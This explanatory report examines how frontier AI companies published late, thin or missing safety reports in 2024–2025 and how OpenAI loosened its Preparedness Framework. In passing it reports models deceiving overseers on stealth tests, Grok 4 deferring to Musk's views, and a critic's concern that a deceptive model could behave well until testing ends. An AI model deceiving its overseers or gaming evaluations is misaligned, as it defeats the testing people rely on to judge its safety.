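# Public and press reception of weakened or late frontier AI safety documents, 2024–2025

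## What AI companies had promised to publish, and by when

Frontier AI safety documents are the reports and policies in which developers of the most capable AI models describe the dangers they test for and the safeguards they apply. A frontier model is at or near the highest capability available when it is released, though companies and critics dispute which releases count. Between July 2023 and May 2024, most of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised governments that they would publish such documents. By the end of 2025, several of them had released models without the promised report, missed a deadline or loosened a published policy. Whether the companies broke their promises depends on the exact wording, which is looser than much of the later criticism suggests.

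### Two kinds of document

A safety report explains how a company tested a single model and what risks it found. Companies call these reports "system cards" or "model cards", names that Nolan and Kahn (2025) treat as equivalent in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The reports usually cover biological weapons. Anthropic ran trials to see how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open set of biology questions, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI rated its o1-preview model "medium" risk because it could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats.

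A safety framework is a company's standing policy on severe risks from all its frontier models. The company names dangerous capabilities in advance, sets thresholds for them, and says what it will do when a model crosses one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which a model reaches if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the next threshold, Critical, if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for these models while they are still in development.

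The report lets outsiders check whether the company followed its framework. It shows whether the company judged a model to be above or below a threshold, and on what evidence. Without it, only the company and any government tester with access to the model can check compliance.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the sixth of the eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations, significant limitations that affect appropriate use, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers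 try to make the model misbehave. Companies could leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

The companies took on these commitments "immediately" and intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The sixth commitment sets no deadline for publishing a report after a release, which a company that publishes three weeks later can cite in its defense. But the preamble gives some support to critics who expect the report on launch day, because it includes publishing test results in the duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public".

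Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024, which brought the total to 16. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in early 2025, but nobody undid the commitments, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

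### The G7 code of conduct

On 30 October 2023 the G7 governments issued a voluntary code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Its third action calls for "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases", with much the same contents as the White House reports. Its fifth calls on developers to disclose their risk management policies, a looser version of the safety framework.

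It is harder to say which companies promised to follow the G7 code of conduct. Governments wrote it, organisations "may endorse" it, and it has no signatory list or deadline. Nolan and Kahn count Google among the companies that committed to comply, whereas Wang and colleagues observe that companies did not sign on to the code as they did to national commitments. A firmer list appeared only in February 2025, when the OECD (2025), the intergovernmental economic organisation, opened a reporting scheme to monitor the code. It named 13 companies that had pledged to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Meta or xAI, and invited first reports by 15 April 2025. By May 2026 the number of pledges had passed 50, according to the OECD (2026). These reports describe how a company manages risk in general, so a company can complete one without having published a safety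 report on its newest model.

### The Seoul commitments

The only promise with a real deadline came on 21 May 2024, at a summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That summit met in Paris in February 2025, and several signatories missed the deadline. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in the week before the summit, bringing the number of signatories to 20.

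The signatories also agreed that each company's framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain how the company would keep its models below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The text allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company makes the change public and gives its reasons. A company that loosens its framework and publicly explains why has therefore complied with the wording of the Seoul text.

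Under paragraph VII, companies agree to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, unless openness would add to the danger or reveal commercial secrets to an extent that outweighs the benefit to society. Each company decides for itself whether the exception applies. It should still share the details it withholds from the public with trusted actors, such as its home government. Under paragraph VIII, companies agree to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it. A company that involves no outsiders can therefore comply by saying so.

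In April 2025, Google did not answer when asked whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still had no safety report, to British or American government testers. Nolan and Kahn thought this potentially breached paragraph VIII. Google could have argued that the paragraph is about a company's general process and does not require it to account for each model.

The Seoul text also repeats the earlier pledge to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". This clause is vaguer than the 2023 wording and does not mention a report for each release. It is the most important clause for xAI, Elon Musk's company, because xAI never joined the White House list.

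### Which models the promises covered

Each text also applies only to certain models, and these limits differ enough that the outcome of some disputes depends on which text is used. One example is whether a text covers a company's best model so far when a rival already sells a better one.

| Text | Models covered | Is the company's new model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | No |
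| White House, September 2023 | Those more powerful than the company's own most advanced model | Yes |
| G7 code, October 2023 | "All new significant releases of advanced AI systems" | Yes, if the release is significant |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | Only if it draws level with the best |

The September wording comes from the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Wang and colleagues treat it as a change to the commitments as a whole, but one of the original seven companies could argue that it signed the narrower July text. The July wording also exempts most smaller and cheaper versions of existing models, which make up a large share of what companies release.

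### Promises without penalties

None of these texts contains a penalty. The White House called its list "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor whether companies kept to it. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine credited the commitments with "some measure of accountability" while binding rules moved slowly through the legislative process. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public, so a broken promise could in principle lead to a case, but the promises themselves give no one the power to act on a breach.

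Only reputation and politics were left to hold companies to the Seoul commitments, and some supporters counted on that pressure. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety", in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In the same announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

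There was already some reason to doubt that embarrassment would be enough to make companies keep their promises. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had yet to give the promised access to the UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), the government's testing body. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary commitments were sufficient given this, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

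### What counts as a lapse, and who keeps watch

A lapse is a safety report or framework that falls short of what the company had promised. A document is late if it appears after the model's public release or, for a Seoul framework, after the Paris summit. It is missing if the company has not published it, and becomes late if the company eventually does. It is thin if it leaves out much of the promised content. A framework is weakened if the company has revised it to demand less.

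Dates settle most arguments about whether a report is late, but whether it is too thin is a matter of judgement. Wang and colleagues broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, seven of them about public reporting, and scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%; the average was a little over half. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which are also a selling point, but even OpenAI got none for reporting limitations. Two trained researchers, scoring separately with a written rubric, agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the vague wording of the commitments was a main source of their disagreements. A company accused of publishing a thin report therefore has room to contest the charge.

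METR counted 12 published safety frameworks in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine of them. The other three, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, do not necessarily fall short of the Seoul commitments, which let companies define thresholds by other means, such as estimates of risk.

With no official monitor, outside groups checked whether companies kept their promises. METR's *Published company policies* indexes the frameworks and their successive versions so that readers can compare them, and its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists signatories that have published nothing. METR does not endorse the documents, and it offers help to companies drafting one. The Midas Project, an American watchdog non-profit, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which grades each signatory. When it released its first results in February 2025, its director, Tyler Johnston, said the time had come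 for the signatories "to follow through", according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk. PauseAI, a protest movement that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful systems, uses companies' lapses in its campaigns.

These groups noticed many of the lapses first, and most also want stricter rules. Their tallies help identify lapses, but a company's own documents and their dates are better evidence that a lapse happened.

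### Tracing a consequence to a lapse

Four kinds of consequences could give a voluntary promise some force. The press may report the lapse to people outside the field. The company may lose money as users leave, customers cancel contracts or its share price falls. Politicians may send letters, hold hearings or pass laws. The company may also publish the missing document or handle its next release differently.

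Press coverage is the easiest reaction to establish, because an article about a missing report identifies the report. Company actions, share price changes and legislators' statements are harder, because they may follow a lapse without resulting from it. If a company publishes an overdue safety report a week after a newspaper complains, the complaint may have caused the publication, or the company may have set the date a month earlier. A share price may fall on the day of a bad headline because the whole market fell. A legislator may cite a lapse in a speech for a bill that she drafted before the lapse.

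We can therefore say that a lapse caused one of these outcomes only if the outcome followed the lapse soon enough for a link to be plausible, no other explanation accounts for it better, and a participant in the decision or a document from the time cites the lapse as a reason. If only the timing fits, we can say only that the outcome is consistent with an effect.

This standard is strict and will miss some real effects. A company that publishes its next report on time to avoid more bad press has little reason to say so, and the decision may leave no public trace. The standard is therefore more reliable for showing that a lapse had an effect than for showing that it had none.

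## Safety reports that came late, thin or not at all

Most complaints about safety reports concerned six releases between May 2024 and July 2025, three from OpenAI and one each from Google, Meta and xAI.

| Model | Public release | First safety report | Days between | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 | A report covering voice as well as text would follow |
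| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | The report would come when more users got access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | The release was "experimental" |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April 2025 | 5 April 2025 | 0 | None needed on timing; critics called the report thin |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | – | It was "not a frontier model" |
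| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 (date on the document) | 42 | None; an adviser said that xAI had run tests |

Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for reports on individual models, so a delay of some weeks between a model's release and its report does not prove that a company broke a promise. The company's reason for the delay and the report's content are better evidence of whether it did.

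### Two late reports from OpenAI and a thin one from Meta

GPT-4o's system card took the longest to appear. OpenAI released the model for text and images in May 2024 with only a summary of its risk ratings, none above "medium", and promised a system card that would also cover the voice features it was still holding back. The plan to cover voice explains why the full report came in August, but not why OpenAI didn't publish its text and image results in May, when ChatGPT users began using those features. Only the White House and G7 promises applied at the release, because OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments eight days later. OpenAI published the report even though it could have argued that the White House promise did not cover GPT-4o, which it had presented as matching its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code.

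Deep Research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. TIME counted 22 days between its release and its safety report, known as a system card. The gap was 23 days by OpenAI's own dates, which are 2 February for *Introducing deep research* (2025) and 25 February for the system card. At first only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan had access. OpenAI expected to open the tool to the cheaper Plus plan "in about a month" if its safety checks went well, according to a forum's copy of the announcement, *OpenAI introduces deep research in ChatGPT* (2025). In a note added the day after launch, OpenAI promised to publish the system card when Plus subscribers got access, and it did both on the same day.

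OpenAI's explanation was therefore consistent, but the White House promise covers "public releases", and a product that anyone can buy is public. The delay also held back a significant finding. Deep Research ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released, and Pro subscribers had been using the tool for three weeks when OpenAI warned in the card that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

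Meta published its Llama 4 report on the day of release, but the report was criticized for its content. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, found it similar in length and detail to the short report that Google published eleven days later. Meta wrote that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people plan attacks with chemical or biological weapons, but gave no results. The White House text excuses a company from disclosing such tests where that would be irresponsible, but it is hard to see how stating only the outcome would help an attacker. Meta also had more reason than most companies to state it, because it offered Llama 4 for download and could not withdraw the model if outsiders later found a problem.

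### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from release to technical report

The Gemini case is the best documented. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelled "Experimental", without publishing anything about its safety tests. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the protest movement PauseAI, anyone could use the model for free from that day. TIME reported that within days Google had also rolled it out to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, saying on X that it wanted to get "our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

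On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had run tests before the release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to Nolan and Kahn. The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. She said Google's plan was to release a model in a limited way, collect feedback, improve it, and publish a model card when it went into production. She added that Google had already run the safety tests.

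The model card appeared on 16 April, after Google had relabelled the model "Preview". Kahn and Nolan put its length at six pages and TIME at eight. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a cover and seven numbered pages, which makes eight, although the last page holds little more than a six-item list of safeguards.

Much of the card covers the model's design, training hardware and benchmark scores. The safety results fill one small table of five automated tests, which compares the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. On text, for example, the new model violated Google's content policies 3.6 percentage points less often. Google named over-refusal and tone as the main safety limitations, since refusals could still sound "preachy". It said it had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, and promised a report on them "soon". The card did not mention outside testers.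 Google also said it would publish only one detailed technical report per model family. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, worried that Google might then publish no separate results for versions adapted to tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the base model.

On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included results on dangerous capabilities. Google's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Google sets alert thresholds well below these levels to give itself time to prepare. According to the 9 May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which covers both the March model and a newer version, the March model reached no critical level but passed the alert threshold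 for giving significant help with high-impact cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach that critical level within months, and it responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its safeguards.

| Area | What Google reported for the March model |
|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | Solved 75 of 76 easy, 10 of 13 medium and 1 of 13 hard |
| Biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Detailed technical knowledge, but no consistent help past the key bottlenecks |
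| AI research | Roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average |
| Deceiving its overseers | Solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 on awareness of its own situation |

The public had been using the model for more than a month before Google published these findings. Google also recalculated the scores from the April card less than a month after publishing them. The model's reported gain over Gemini 1.5 Pro in following instructions while remaining safe shrank from 12.6 points to 4.3, and its improvement in text safety grew from 3.6 points to 7.0. Google attributed the differences to improved tests.

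The longer card also mentioned "third party external testers" but did not name them or report what they found. Google did not run its own open-ended assessment of chemical risks and pointed to the outside testers for that work, so the public got no findings from it.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available on 17 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google's longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers the whole model family, as promised. PauseAI found that none of the reports Google published up to June named the outside testers or disclosed whether governments had taken part. At the end of August, when TIME covered an open letter from 60 UK parliamentarians, Google named UK AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. It had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March.

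### Whether an experimental release counts

The White House commitments require a report for a significant "public release" and do not exempt experiments. Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users. The model was also powerful enough to be covered under any version of the commitments, since Google described it as its most advanced model and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

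Google's own documents also weaken the case for the "Experimental" label. In a footnote to the May card, Google explained that the model it had previously called "Preview" was the "Experimental" model of 25 March. The benchmark scores in the April card came from that version, so Google had changed the model's name before publishing the card but had not changed the model. Google also used the experimental version in a paid product. According to its *The latest AI news we announced in April*, Gemini Advanced subscribers could use Google's Deep Research tool on "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental".

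The Seoul text leaves a little more room to argue that an experimental release is not a deployment, because it has companies promise to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it. But that clause covers testing, so the argument would excuse Google only for releasing the model untested, which Google denies having done. The clause on publishing information about capabilities and limitations does not depend on deployment.

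The White House text sets no deadline, so a report published 22 days after the release still counts. If timing were the only issue, Google could fairly call the suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". But the text also calls for the results of safety evaluations and adversarial testing, and the April card had almost no results from evaluations of dangerous capabilities and none from adversarial testing. The earliest date on which Google can claim to have largely met the promise is 28 April, 34 days after the release.

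PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of the first Seoul commitment, on assessing risk, and of "explicitly" violating the eighth, on explaining the role of outsiders. "Explicitly" is too strong because the eighth is loosely worded. Sharing the model with UK AISI after release does not clearly breach the Seoul text either, since companies need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". It does fall short of the Bletchley agreement on testing before release.

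### Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model

OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1, that the model fell outside the scope of its safety reports, holds up better. The company said it would not publish a report because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models with a report on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1. But it was already selling other reasoning models on 14 April, so its argument did not depend on o3 and o4-mini being available by then.

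The White House promise covers models "overall more powerful" than the industry's best, or, in the September 2023 version, than the company's own best. Google's model cards for Gemini include the scores that rivals reported for their own models. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3%, against 79.7% for OpenAI's older o3-mini. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% and o3-mini 49.3%. Companies ran this test with different supporting software, so a gap of five points is not decisive. Still, GPT-4.1 was plausibly a step forward in coding, a skill hackers need, and the word "overall" allowed OpenAI to leave that gain out.

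Critics can argue in two ways that the commitments cover GPT-4.1 despite the word "frontier". The G7 code covers "all new significant releases", and a company would struggle to describe GPT-4.1 as insignificant, though the code has no list of signatories. The July 2023 White House text, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, gives examples of the "current industry frontier", including GPT-4 and Claude 2. GPT-4.1 is well within scope if "current" means July 2023, but outside it if "current" means the day of release, which seems the more natural reading for a frontier that moves.

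The Seoul definition, which covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, also favours OpenAI, so its defence holds under both texts it had clearly signed. But the public does not know how risky GPT-4.1 was. OpenAI advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o. Tests of GPT-4o had found certain risks below the level at which the company would hold a model back, and Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that level.

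### Tests that companies ran but did not publish

Google, OpenAI and an adviser to xAI all answered criticism by saying that the company had tested its model. This is a weak defence for Google and OpenAI, because the White House commitments treat testing and publishing as separate duties. A company that tests its model but publishes nothing meets the first commitment, on adversarial testing, but breaks the sixth, on public reporting. The commitments allow companies to withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities when disclosing them would be irresponsible. Google's Gemini card of 28 April suggests that this exception excuses little, since its 17 pages cover weapons, hacking and deception without giving instructions for any of them.

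xAI had promised less, since it was bound only by the Seoul text, whose clause on public reporting does not mention test results. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a system card existed or would follow, and got no reply. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, wrote on X that the company had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results. That would satisfy the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment, if the tests came first. It does not satisfy the promise of public transparency about how a company implements the commitments. xAI could have claimed that openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but it did not offer that or any other reason.

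xAI did eventually publish a model card for Grok 4, which bears the date 20 August. TIME nevertheless reported on 29 August that the company had yet to release any safety report for the model. Either xAI put the document online some days after its date or the magazine missed it. In both cases the public had gone at least six weeks with nothing but an adviser's word.

An unpublished test is also hard to assess, even when the company is telling the truth. Nolan reports that after releasing Grok 4, xAI found that the model looked up what Musk or the company had said on a subject when asked for its opinion. Users could not know whether xAI had tested for this and missed it or had never tested for it. In the same article Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, an xAI competitor, reasonably wondered what tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly.

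The Gemini documents raise a similar doubt about timing. Bankston thought the missing results in the April card suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model", though he allowed that it might have chosen to withhold them. Google had written in that card that it ran a range of evaluations "prior to release", including dangerous-capability tests. The May edition omits that phrase. In it, Google also explains that its tests of an earlier model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

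This reasoning follows from the alert thresholds, because Google assumes that if a model stays below one, models developed before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. The Seoul promise to "assess" risks before deployment may well permit this inference, but it is not the same as testing the new model, and in this case the new model passed an alert threshold. This does not prove that Google ran the tests late, since an editor may have cut three words for style. A dated list of tests would show whether it did, but neither card includes one.

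Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, a newsletter commentary, explains why the timing mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Google claimed to have overtaken both companies. Until 28 April, outsiders could not tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro posed the same danger. Google then reported that the model did not reach the critical level, but users had already taken the risk by then.

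### How 16 companies scored on the White House promises

Despite the attention these six cases attracted, the companies behind them were closer to the best than the worst at publishing before 2025, according to a scoring study by Wang and colleagues presented at AIES, a peer-reviewed conference on AI and ethics. Each of the study's 30 questions quotes a clause of the White House commitments. The team collected documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, used an automated search to find more, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Where a question concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship. Two scorers supported each score with a quotation, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

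The overall scores cover all eight commitments and range from 13.3% to 83.3%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, the members of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, had the six highest scores, all at least 66%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

The companies averaged 64% on public reporting, above their 53% average across all the questions, but much of that came from easy points. All 16 reported their models' capabilities and 15 reported inappropriate uses. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Five companies got the point for reporting the results of adversarial testing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI got both points. Microsoft scored 73.3% overall but got no point for publishing safety evaluations.

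Even the point for safety evaluations was not hard to earn. Amazon got it for reporting that it had evaluated chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It did not get the point for adversarial testing because it described its methods but left out the results. Google's April card for Gemini 2.5 Pro listed tests and gave a few scores, so it would probably have earned the point for safety evaluations too. Such a score can separate companies that publish something from those that publish nothing, but it is a poor measure of whether a report is thin.

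The study also does not measure lateness. None of its 30 questions covers when a company published its report, so one that arrived 87 days after the model would count the same as one published on launch day. The study relies on public documents, which is a serious limit for commitments such as protecting a model from theft, where a company may do the work without disclosing it. This matters much less for public reporting, where the commitment is to publish. Some of the study's figures are also inconsistent. The average score for protecting models from theft is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, so small differences between companies mean little.

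The scoring's main limit for the cases here is its cutoff date, because it ended before any of the 2025 releases. It also leaves out xAI, which was not a signatory. At the end of 2024, Google and Meta both had the point for publishing safety evaluations. By mid-April 2025, critics were accusing Google of publishing late and both companies of publishing too little.

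## Safety frameworks that were loosened or overdue

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI tests its models against this framework, so changing it alters what later safety reports must show. The Seoul text lets a company revise its framework if it does so publicly and explains why. Whether OpenAI met that condition depends largely on which promises it dropped and whether it acknowledged dropping them.

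### What OpenAI changed

The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dates from December 2023. The second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), ends with OpenAI's list of twelve key changes. In his newsletter commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned that this list is incomplete, and a comparison of the two versions confirms this.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | In OpenAI's list of changes? |
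|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical | Yes |
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Outside the framework | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | A research topic | Yes |
| Versions fine-tuned for misuse | OpenAI will test them | An example of what it may do before releasing a model's weights | No |
| Outside audits | Independent auditors will check the results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted | No |
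| Unknown risks | A continual search for new kinds | Periodic review of the tracked list | No |
| Safety drills | Recommended at least yearly | A lower priority than continuous testing | Yes |
| A rival's unsafe release | Not mentioned | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements | Yes |

Under the first version, OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, "model autonomy" (the ability to act without human direction), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It rated each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the second rating was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. OpenAI said it was dropping "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational part in its safety work, which is an odd reason, since medium was the highest rating at which it could release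 a model.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk ones. This overstated the change, because the old limit applied to a model's risk rating after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards brought its risk down to medium. Mowshowitz, who dislikes much of the revision, concluded that the rule for high-risk models was functionally unchanged.

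OpenAI changed the standard that safeguards have to meet. In 2023 it defined medium risk. For weapons, a medium-risk model could help experts create a known threat but could not enable people with only basic training to do so. Now safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI does not define "sufficiently". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a reviewer on an AI safety forum complained that the phrase would suit any level of danger.

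OpenAI had a good reason to change how it checks its safeguards. It used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, so a model that refused a plain request would pass even if a determined user could trick it into answering. OpenAI now has to work out how each kind of harm could happen, choose safeguards against it, and decide how to measure whether they work. This is a better method, but it leaves outsiders without a fixed level to hold the company to.

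OpenAI also changed the thresholds. In 2023, a model counted as high risk if it helped an expert develop any new biological or chemical threat, and as critical if it enabled anyone to create a known one. In the second version, a new threat counts only if it is "highly dangerous", in which case the model is Critical, and enabling anyone to create a known threat is at most High. OpenAI included neither change in its list of revisions. Mowshowitz thought the biological thresholds had become stronger, which is hard to reconcile with the removal of two triggers.

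OpenAI made its critical threshold for cybersecurity easier to reach. To be rated critical, a model previously had to find and exploit serious flaws in all software projects without human help. It now has to do so only in many well-defended critical systems.

OpenAI split "model autonomy" into separate parts. Under the first version, a model that could support and copy itself with little human instruction was critical. Replication is now a research category, which has no threshold. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement as a tracked risk but raised the critical threshold. A model used to be critical if it did AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to halve the computing needed. Now it must be a superhuman research scientist, or spend several months producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time OpenAI needed in 2024. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI would have trained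 several generations of more powerful models before it knew that a model had met the second condition.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI rated a model's persuasion as medium if its writing was as convincing as typical human work, such as an opinion piece from a reputable newspaper. A high rating meant the model matched a "country-wide change agent", and a critical rating meant it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), so when the company stopped rating persuasion, its models were one level below the rating that would have required OpenAI to act.

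OpenAI said persuasion fell outside the framework because it covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

The first version of OpenAI's framework set a similar threshold for severe harm, and OpenAI thought then that persuasion could meet it. OpenAI wrote that a model at the high level could dramatically affect elections and that one at the critical level would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation states. It did not explain in 2025 why such a model would no longer threaten severe harm.

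There are reasonable arguments for dropping persuasion. A safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that persuasion is hard to test before release and a less clear-cut risk than weapons or hacking. The forum reviewer also thought dropping it seemed right, but remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. OpenAI had tested for deception as part of persuasion, and the new version covers deception in a research category called "Undermining Safeguards".

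Mowshowitz made the best argument against the change. OpenAI tracks only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and he pointed out that harm from a very persuasive model may be impossible to remedy because the model could persuade people not to try. OpenAI's remaining measures mostly take effect after release, and no result on persuasion can now hold a model back under the framework. By contrast, Google's framework covered harmful manipulation and Nvidia's covered persuasion and manipulation by December 2025, according to METR.

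### OpenAI's case for the revision

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the revision had a sharper focus, clearer guidance and stronger safeguard requirements. Parts of the new text support this.

The clearest improvement concerns models that OpenAI uses internally. The first version had one sentence on the danger that a model might pursue harmful aims of its own. The second requires OpenAI to have safeguards against this before it uses a model with High cybersecurity capability on a large scale inside the company. It also covers AI agents that are never released to the public, if they are a substantial advance in capability. The forum reviewer said the framework's attention to internal use was much better than before, but found the proposed evidence poor. OpenAI would count good behaviour in tests as evidence that a model is safe, and a deceptive model could behave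 well until testing ended.

OpenAI also strengthened its promise on Critical models. Under the first version, it could continue development if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. It now says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it also expects to revise the framework again before any of its models becomes Critical, so this promise may change before it applies.

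Unlike the first version, the second version of the framework lists what OpenAI will publish about major releases: the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for releasing the model. OpenAI may still summarise or redact these disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property. Its accompanying announcement promises findings "with each frontier model release", but OpenAI had just excused GPT-4.1 from such reporting by saying it was not a frontier model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

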